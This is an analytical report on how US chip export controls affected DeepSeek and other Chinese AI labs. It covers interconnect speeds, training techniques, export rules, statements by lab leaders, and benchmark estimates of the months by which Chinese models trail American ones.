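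A shortage of chips probably constrained DeepSeek more than slow links between them did. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network design could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they deployed just over 2,000. They did not say which policies they meant. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had access to 10,000 H800s, unless the company kept the rest elsewhere or needed them for other work. Even so, a cluster eight times as large would have helped far more than faster links, which might have saved a few days.

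### Methods that help on any chip

Much of DeepSeek's engineering would have been worthwhile without export controls.

| Method | What it reduces | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding tensor parallelism | Traffic over NVLink | Mainly owners of H800s and other chips with slow links |
| Choosing experts from at most four servers | Traffic over InfiniBand | Anyone training a large mixture-of-experts model across many servers |
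| Sending tokens at 8-bit precision | Traffic over both networks | The same developers |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data or work | Anyone dividing a model into stages, especially with heavy traffic |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Computing time and memory | Anyone whose chips support it |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory needed to answer users | Anyone running a language model |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Time needed to write an answer | Anyone running a language model |

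Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles a chip's theoretical speed, but rounding errors can ruin training. Hopper chips make this worse because they keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up long series of 8-bit products. DeepSeek's software moved the running totals to more precise parts of the chip after every 128 products. It also scaled numbers in small groups, so that one unusually large value would not reduce the precision of all the others. In tests on two smaller models, the error in predicting text stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. The H100 has the same limitation, so its owners could use the same methods.

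Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory V3 needs to store a conversation and has little to do with links between chips. V3 uses about 70 kilobytes per token, while the largest Llama 3.1 model uses 516. V3 can also guess an extra token ahead and then check it. These guesses were right 80% to 90% of the time, which let V3 generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

DualPipe belongs partly in both groups. DeepSeek built it mainly to hide V3's heavy network traffic, but reported that it also reduces waiting in models that communicate much less.

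This limits how much of DeepSeek's innovation can be attributed to scarcity. Only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism, and the memory savings that made this possible, follow closely from the H800's slower NVLink. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers because of the speed of InfiniBand, which American labs had to work with too.

It also weakens Ben Thompson's argument, which CSIS cited, that DeepSeek's methods point to H800s, since several of those methods would also have suited a cluster of H100s. DeepSeek's NVLink measurement is better evidence of H800s, if the company reported it honestly. A speed of 160 GB/s is reasonable for an H800, which can reach 200 GB/s in one direction, but would be very poor for an H100, which can reach 450 GB/s.

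### Link speed when models answer users

Training can hide slow communication because the chips always have other batches to work on. A user waiting for an answer is harder to accommodate, since the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far the network limits this speed. They imagined a system in which each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time, with each token going to nine experts. Data travels out at one byte per number and back at two. Over InfiniBand, one exchange takes

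(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds.

DeepSeek's schedule alternates between two batches, which doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. Across 61 layers, that comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens a second.

They then repeated the calculation for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell system that connects 72 GPUs by NVLink at 900 GB/s in each direction. An exchange takes 6.7 microseconds on this system, which raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens a second. A 4,000-token answer would take at least a minute on the InfiniBand system but could take less than four seconds on the NVL72.

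These are theoretical limits, and the engineers did not test the faster one. The engineers assumed that computation takes no longer than communication, which is often untrue for long conversations. Guessing tokens ahead can also raise the speed above 67 tokens a second. But the slower limit is at least realistic, because Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek's own service produced about 50 tokens a second for each R1 user.

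A cluster of H100s with the same InfiniBand cards would also be limited to 67 tokens a second whenever the experts are in different servers, so the calculation does not distinguish the H800 from the H100. The NVL72 is faster because it puts 72 GPUs on the fast network instead of eight. The 2022 rule measured only the speed of each chip's links, not how many chips those links can connect.

Generating answers faster also helps in training reasoning models. R1 learned by writing millions of attempts at problems, and Zhao and colleagues identified the speed of generating such attempts as a serious bottleneck. A limit on link speed might therefore slow the development of reasoning models more than it slowed V3's pre-training.

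### The return of bandwidth to the rules

Link speed became part of US export policy again in April 2025. Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to obtain a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and it often limits how fast a model can answer. The new requirement avoided the weakness of the 2022 test, because a chip could need a licence for its links even if its memory was slow. But the government issued the requirement as an instruction to one company and published no threshold for others to follow.

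The government justified the restriction by citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion operations a second at 64 bits, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2023 that such systems typically have thousands of processors in one place, joined by a fast network such as InfiniBand. Link speed therefore remained relevant to clusters after it was dropped from the test for single chips.

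The Institute for Progress suspected that both DeepSeek's V3 cluster and a Tencent facility with H20s exceeded the limit of 200 quadrillion operations a second, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Whether DeepSeek's cluster did depends on which arithmetic counts. Its 2,048 chips would reach the limit if each performed about 98 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates Hopper chips at about 67 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which would put the cluster below the limit. Each chip is several times faster with a shortened 32-bit format that Nvidia designed for AI, which would put the cluster far above it.

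In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for the H200 case by case, without limiting the speed of chip-to-chip links. A chip qualifies if its processing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth limit covers only traffic between the chip and its memory, according to JD Supra. The H200 has a score of about 15,800 and the same 900 GB/s NVLink as the H100, so a Chinese lab that obtained a licensed supply would not be held back by the H800's slower links.

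Applicants must state a chip's interconnect bandwidth and explain any changes to its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must then confirm the stated performance. These conditions would make it hard for a company to repeat what Nvidia did with the A800 without officials noticing, and they let officials consider link speed when deciding on a licence.

V3 suggests that leaving links out of the main test is reasonable for training, as long as the limit on processing power is strict. Slower NVLink held DeepSeek back far less than the H20's lower processing power would have. A processing limit alone is less adequate for serving users. A chip with modest processing power can still be valuable if it has fast memory and fast links to many other chips, and a rule meant to restrict such systems would have to measure how many chips the fast network connects.

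## What Chinese lab leaders said about compute

Liang Wenfeng complained about American chip bans well before DeepSeek's engineers blamed "policy and regulatory constraints" for the size of their cluster. He rarely speaks in public. Business Recorder counted two media interviews up to early 2025, both with the Chinese outlet Waves, in 2023 and 2024. Defenders of the controls often quote a remark from the second, published in July 2024.

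### The 2024 interview

When Waves asked Liang whether he planned to raise money, he said he had no plans to in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in ChinaTalk's translation; the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips. The translation is sound, since the Chinese original contains the same contrast and uses the word for an embargo.

Liang made the remark in passing to Chinese readers, five months before V3 came out. He wasn't asking anyone for money and had no reason to think US officials were listening, so the remark is better evidence than most of what Chinese executives have said since. But he said only that chips were a bigger problem for DeepSeek than money.

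When Liang discussed Chinese AI in general, he put other problems ahead of compute. He said Chinese companies had enough capital to innovate but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people. In his view, the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation. He also said more investment does not necessarily produce more innovation, or the big companies would already have monopolised it.

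Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones because of their methods, not their supply of chips. He thought less efficient model designs and training techniques doubled the compute they needed, and that it doubled again because their models learned less from the same data. A lab with this handicap would need four times as many chips to match an American rival, even if it could buy them freely. If it had a tenth of the rival's chips, it could do only a fortieth as much.

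DeepSeek seems to have reduced this handicap quickly. Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that the company was about six months behind in software efficiency. If efficiency improves four- to sixfold a year, six months of progress is a factor of about 2 to 2.5.

Liang said in the interview that his researchers could use the training cluster without approval. The Chinese text, but not the translation, adds that DeepSeek set no limit on how many GPUs they could use. This is some evidence against a severe shortage, because a lab desperate for chips would normally ration them. But DeepSeek was a small company, and it could have had enough chips for everyone's experiments without having enough for a much larger model.

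### DeepSeek's written statements

DeepSeek's researchers reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) that their new model matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on reasoning tests but had less world knowledge than leading proprietary models such as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. They attributed the knowledge gap to "fewer total training FLOPs" and said they planned to use more compute in pre-training.

The explanation is plausible, because a model learns most of its facts in pre-training, while later stages can greatly improve its reasoning. R1 had shown the same pattern a year earlier, when it matched o1 in mathematics but was far behind on factual questions. The researchers also listed two weaknesses that they did not attribute to compute. V3.2 needed longer answers to reach the same quality, and it was worse at complex tasks, which they proposed to address by improving the base model and their post-training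 methods. They didn't mention export controls, so the paper is evidence that compute limited the model, but not of why DeepSeek used so little.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it acknowledged that it was short of chips for serving customers. The larger version, V4-Pro, cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's new systems arrived in large numbers in the second half of the year.

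This explanation only partly fits DeepSeek's later prices. DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% within about a month, long before the date it had given for the Huawei systems. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* lists the reduced price as 6 yuan per million output tokens, which implies a launch price of about 24 yuan. In August, DeepSeek raised the price for use during Beijing working hours to 27 yuan, as Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported.

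Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek had at first set a high price because it feared too much demand, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If so, the April statement described a shortage that the company expected, and the shortage turned out milder than it feared. The higher daytime price in August suggests that capacity had become tight at busy hours, although DeepSeek may just have wanted more revenue.

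### The leaked investor meeting

Liang's fullest account of compute comes from a nearly four-hour meeting with potential investors on 20 May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reported that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. But 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, reported that institutions that invested in the company had told China's National Business Daily it was genuine. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) warned that speech recognition software had produced the text and that names and numbers could be wrong.

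By this account, Liang told the investors that the gap between Chinese and American AI came from computing resources, and that the apparent gaps in talent, models and applications followed from it. He argued that Chinese researchers were just as able but had fewer chips, so they could run fewer experiments and learned less. DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what its chips could train, and it was nowhere near the point where larger models would stop helping. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, summarised his view as being that China lagged by six to 18 months, mainly because it had less compute.

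Liang said DeepSeek itself had about 20,000 "H" equivalents, presumably H100s, and that most had arrived in the previous month or two. That would mean the company had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s until early 2026. SemiAnalysis's estimate for January 2025 works out to 27,800. The chips DeepSeek had disclosed, the V3 cluster and High-Flyer's old A100s, come to only about 5,300, which is much closer to the total Liang's statement implies than to SemiAnalysis's estimate.

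He may have left out chips that DeepSeek rented or that High-Flyer used, and a founder raising money to buy chips has a reason to understate his stock. If the number is roughly right, Amodei was wrong that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American labs. Brundage was right that DeepSeek was already short of chips in 2024, although it still came close to o1.

Liang also said that even 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) would not be enough for DeepSeek to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He believed that those models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions for Chinese models, and that training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

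American labs do not publish these sizes, so the comparison is a guess, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Training a model with 800 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company used less than that for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. If 20,000 H100s ran at 40% of their rated speed, they would need nearly five months:

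10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 12.5 million seconds, or 145 days.

DeepSeek could therefore have attempted such a run, but only by using all its chips and stopping its research and its service to customers. Renting chips for the run would cost about $140 million, a fiftieth of the sum Liang mentioned. His claim makes sense only if he included the cost of buying the chips, doing the research and serving the finished model. He said that preparing for such a model would take far more experiments than DeepSeek could run.

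Money had also become a larger part of his explanation. In 2024 he had no plans to raise any. By 2026 he said that Chinese labs trailed partly because they could not buy chips and partly because they invested much less than American labs. Yet he doubted that DeepSeek could spend even 20 billion yuan on chips that year, because so few were for sale at a reasonable price. The effects of money and chip bans are hard to separate, since scarcity raises the price of the chips that do reach China.

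Liang had an obvious reason to stress compute to the investors, because he wanted their money for chips, but he also had a reason not to exaggerate how far behind DeepSeek was. His remarks were not aimed at Washington. The host asked the audience not to pass on sensitive details such as chip counts, and according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the leak reportedly made Liang so angry that he paused a funding round.

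Liang said that DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant chips", an admission that could bring only trouble if it became public. He did not say whose rules the chips broke, and Chinese authorities have also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products.

### Other companies

Leaders of other Chinese labs described similar limits at a January 2026 conference in Beijing that Bloomberg covered. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute and could devote much of it to next-generation research, while Qwen used most of its compute to serve customers. But he also thought poorer labs might be pushed to design their algorithms and hardware systems together, which is close to Villasenor's argument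 about scarcity.

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening. He said this was because Chinese labs compare themselves with the models they can see, while American companies keep much of their best work private. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, named chipmaking as one of the main obstacles. He gave equal attention to China's weak market for business software and to a shortage of researchers willing to take risks on unproven ideas.

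In a Reddit Q&A in November 2025, Moonshot's staff said they used H800s and had fewer and worse chips than American labs, but made good use of every one. They were promoting a new model, and doing well with poor equipment makes a flattering story. Still, a company trying to look as strong as possible would not have needed to make such a specific admission about its hardware.

Other executives have played down the problem. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily in June 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips. He conceded that Huawei's best chip was a generation behind, but argued that mathematics and large clusters could make up for it. Ren was addressing a national audience during trade talks with the United States, and his company sells the chips he was describing. His concession is more credible than his reassurance, since it went against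 his interests.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Tencent had bought heavily before the rules tightened, so he may well have been right about training. But in November, Tencent expected to invest less that year than planned, which Lau attributed to the supply of AI chips.

Chinese executives can benefit from calling the controls either painful or harmless. Calling them painful excuses the executives' own lag and strengthens the case for state support, which Liang was in a position to seek after China's premier invited him to speak at a symposium on the day R1 came out. But it also gives Washington a reason to keep the controls. Calling them harmless reassures customers and shareholders, and encourages Americans to think the policy is pointless. It is therefore hard to predict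 what an executive who wanted to influence US policy would say, and readers can't decide whom to believe from motives alone.

### What the companies did

Turning away customers is stronger evidence of a compute shortage than a lab leader's statements, because it costs the company money. In January 2026, Zhipu limited daily sales of its coding subscription because demand exceeded its capacity. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Chinese developers were raising prices and withdrawing unlimited-use subscriptions. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its capacity.

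These companies were short of chips for serving users, but the export controls were not the only cause. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also raising prices and limiting use, and Yicai Global reported price rises at Amazon and Microsoft. The cost of high-bandwidth memory had risen more than sixfold in six months. A company in any country can run out of capacity when its product suddenly becomes popular. The controls make the problem harder to fix, because Moonshot cannot simply order Nvidia's latest chips, but its pause does not show how much shorter of capacity it was than an American lab in the same position.

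Liang told the investors that demand, not compute, would ultimately limit DeepSeek's sales of current-generation AI to businesses. Moonshot's experience two months later shows that this was not true of every Chinese lab. Liang also said that he would buy every chip he could get at a reasonable price and was willing to pay a premium. That willingness is more telling than his remark about demand, because it indicates that more chips would matter to DeepSeek.

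### A brake or the main limit

A lack of compute very likely slows Chinese labs. Researchers, founders and a listed company's president have said so to quite different audiences, and the companies have acted accordingly. Ren's reassurance is weak evidence against it.

The stronger claim, that compute matters more than talent, data and money, rests largely on Liang's remarks to investors, and he contradicted it in the same meeting. He said the only serious risk to DeepSeek was losing its staff, and other problems could delay it by perhaps a year but not stop it. He said high-quality training data was a bottleneck that neither money nor chips could quickly remove, because experts need time to produce it. About half of his core researchers were working on it. He expected the next major advance to come from models that keep learning after training, and said looking for a way to do this took ideas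 and very few chips.

Part of the contradiction disappears if a lab's talent determines what it can do and its compute determines how soon. Most defenders of the controls now describe their effect this way too. But if researchers learn by running experiments, as Liang argued, a chip shortage today also leaves a lab with less capable researchers later, and comparing chip counts would not reveal that damage.

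Comparing Chinese companies gives some reason to doubt that compute is the main limit. If it were, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, should have beaten DeepSeek to a model like R1, because they have long had more money and could buy more chips. They did not. Liang's explanation in 2024 was that large companies organise research badly. A lab apparently needs a minimum number of chips before good organisation can make the difference, and DeepSeek had enough in 2024. We cannot tell from the lab leaders' statements whether that minimum is now rising faster than Chinese labs can buy chips.

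## How far DeepSeek's models trail US models

Liang, who estimated that China was six to 18 months behind, and Amodei, who put V3 seven to ten months behind, both run AI companies. Several groups have tried to measure the lag by giving Chinese and American models the same tests. For models released in 2026, their estimates range from about one to ten months.

### Measuring a lag in months

One way to measure how far a Chinese model trails US models is to combine each model's scores on many tests into one number, then find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's number. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64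 days behind.

By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 at that point. The lag is the age of the American model that the Chinese one has matched. Estimating how long Chinese labs will need to match Fable 5.2 requires a forecast.

By the same method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, exactly the time since OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1.

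Combining the scores is the harder step, because a plain average treats easy and hard tests alike. Like Ho and colleagues, CAISI puts models and tests on one scale. It uses item response theory, a method developed for comparing students who sit exams, in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that together best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

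### CAISI's evaluations in 2025

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department, which also includes BIS. It announced its first results on DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared R1, a May 2025 update of R1, and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 tests. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. One American model of similar ability cost 35% less to use than V3.1, on average.

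In December 2025, CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It judged this the most capable Chinese model at its release in November, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | R1 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | OpenAI GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
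| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.0 for the May update, 87.5 for the original | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |

The Chinese models were close to GPT-5 at answering questions and much further behind at hacking. Scores on tests of practical work can also vary widely between evaluators. CAISI's score for R1 on GPQA, a question-answering test, was close to the 71.5% that DeepSeek had reported, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was about half the 49.2% that DeepSeek had reported.

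On the software repair test, each tester chooses the program that lets a model read files and run commands, and sets a limit on how much text the model may produce. CAISI has acknowledged that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of such choices.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its evaluation a week later. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier because it performed much like GPT-5, released in August 2025. CAISI used nine tests in five subjects:

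| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% | 73% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% | No score |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 74% | 72% | 79% | 74% |
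| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% | 92% |
| Combined ability score | 800 | 999 | 1260 | 749 |

GPT-5.5 came out a day before V4 and scored 460 points higher, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

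V4 did much worse on the two tests whose questions are not public than on most of the public tests. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, and has not released it. The other is ARC-AGI-2, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the puzzles used here largely private. Developers can't easily train a model on questions they have never seen.

CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's own results would make V4 about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek's researchers made a more modest claim in their text, writing that V4 trailed the frontier by approximately three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. They also conceded in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it had less general knowledge than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The actual disagreement was therefore between a lag of eight months and one of three to six months.

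DeepSeek had overtaken its American rivals on cost. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as good as V4 and not much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It then compared the cost of using each model on tasks that both solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. If DeepSeek's later 75% price cut applied to all of V4's charges, it made V4 cheaper on all seven tests until the August price increase.

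In this evaluation, CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months". It did not write that the gap was widening, but many readers also concluded this from its chart, where the straight trend lines for each country's best models move apart.

CAISI's next report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), found a smaller lag. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The lag was therefore about six months overall, and about four months in hacking.

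### Was eight months too long?

Brand and Lambert (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of a newsletter on open-weight models. They pointed out that V4's low combined score came from three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The table supports this, as V4 trails GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on each of these tests and by no more than seven on any other. CAISI gives each subject equal weight, and V4 took only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning, so the three tests made up about half of its result.

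This is partly how the method should work. V4 and GPT-5.5 both score at least 96% on the mathematics tests, so the information about the gap between them has to come mostly from harder tests. But three tests are few, and each is open to dispute. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 and estimated the rest, it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench.

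CAISI matched V4 with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. But on the eight tests that the May and July reports share, the two models are nearly level, and V4 is slightly ahead on PortBench. The July results leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, so part of the apparent Chinese progress may come from the change of tests.

Brand and Lambert also objected to CAISI's set-up, which gives every model the same simple tools and a fixed budget. Developers train their models to work inside richer programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A simple set-up probably understates what models can do, but it holds back American models too, so its effect on the lag is unclear. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

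The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly constant gap. The suspicion is understandable, because when CAISI's first results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made it clear that "American AI dominates". But for V4, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American counterpart, which it could have left out if it wanted to belittle DeepSeek.

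### Kimi K3 and the independent estimates

By mid-2026, DeepSeek's lag no longer showed how far China as a whole trailed the US. Taboga reports that Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, came third on Artificial Analysis's main index when it appeared in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it beat both in a ranking based on web-design coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

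British and American government testers, by contrast, found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models at hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best American models averaged 20 out of 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers warned that K3's overall hacking score was uncertain because they had estimated it from one benchmark.

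Others have estimated the lag more broadly. Epoch AI combines many tests using a method related to CAISI's, but also estimates how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *How far behind are open models?*, by the developers of the private test WeirdML, used 17 tests and recorded how long open-weight models took to match each score that a closed model had reached first. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, measured only hacking skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared two indexes for K3.

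| Estimate | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
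| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | 3.1 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months |

Some of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with US ones. In 2026 that makes little difference, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

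### Why the estimates disagree

Different indexes emphasize different skills. According to scaling01, tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's main index, and K3 is very good at those. Epoch AI's index includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. For this reason, Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* to treating the gap as a single distance.

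A small change in score can also change the estimated lag by months, because the top American score rises in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. The first American model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, the first American model to match it would have been GPT-5, in August 2025, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so tests of this kind can't reliably distinguish a five-month lag from an eight-month one.

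The difference between public and private tests probably matters most for judging DeepSeek. Developers can train on problems that closely resemble a public test, or fail to remove its questions from their training data. If Chinese labs do this more than American ones, public tests will overstate how well their models compare. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's September report on a smaller model, reports that the model scored 74.2% on a software engineering test, just above Anthropic's Opus 5 at 74.0%. That result alone would imply no lag, but V4's results on PortBench are a reason to wait for tests that DeepSeek did not choose.

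Private tests can overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which could raise its models' scores. The true gap may therefore be smaller than the eight to ten months that private tests show. But *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is probably even larger in real work, since American labs have more business customers to learn from. Similarly, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, even though K3 scored higher on tests they had selected themselves.

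All these estimates are based on public release dates, and American labs hold back some of their best models. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public did not get a model of about that level, Fable 5, until 9 June. Counting from February instead of June adds three and a half months to the lag of a Chinese model that matches it. The practice is not new, as Cloutier and colleagues point out. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training.

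Researchers disagree on whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had shrunk, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models now catch up with each new kind of American model in about half the time they needed for the previous one.

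In July, scaling01 extended the trend on Epoch AI's index and forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. That lag already looks too long, because Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November 2026, after seven months. The indexes differ, so this doesn't refute the forecast, but it is hard to reconcile with a rapidly widening gap. Chinese labs may owe part of this speed to distillation from American models.

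### What a lag can show about the controls

The measured lag does not show how much the controls affected it, because nobody has observed what the lag would have been without them. A lag of seven months could be entirely due to the controls, if Chinese labs with free access to chips would have drawn level, or not due to them at all, if those labs would have trailed by seven months anyway.

Labs that can buy any chip they like give a rough idea of how far a lab can fall behind for reasons other than chip supply. Amazon is one of the world's largest investors in data centres, yet when it released its open-weight model Ergo in December 2026, Raschka put it 175 days behind the frontier, further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Epoch AI's figures, Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored below R1, which was four months older. Having plenty of chips evidently doesn't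 guarantee a short lag. More chips could still help Chinese labs, though, since they may have better researchers or more determined management than the companies they beat.

A lag can also be converted into computing power. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls four- to sixfold a year, a lab that is seven months behind is like one with equally good methods but a third to a half as much compute for its best model. That gap is much smaller than the sixfold American advantage in total computing power that Rhodium Group expects for 2027, which would correspond to a lag of 12 to 16 months. The lag need not match the difference in chips, because American labs spend much of their compute on other things and followers can learn from published work. Still, the comparison suggests that a large advantage in chips gives a fairly short lead in the best model.

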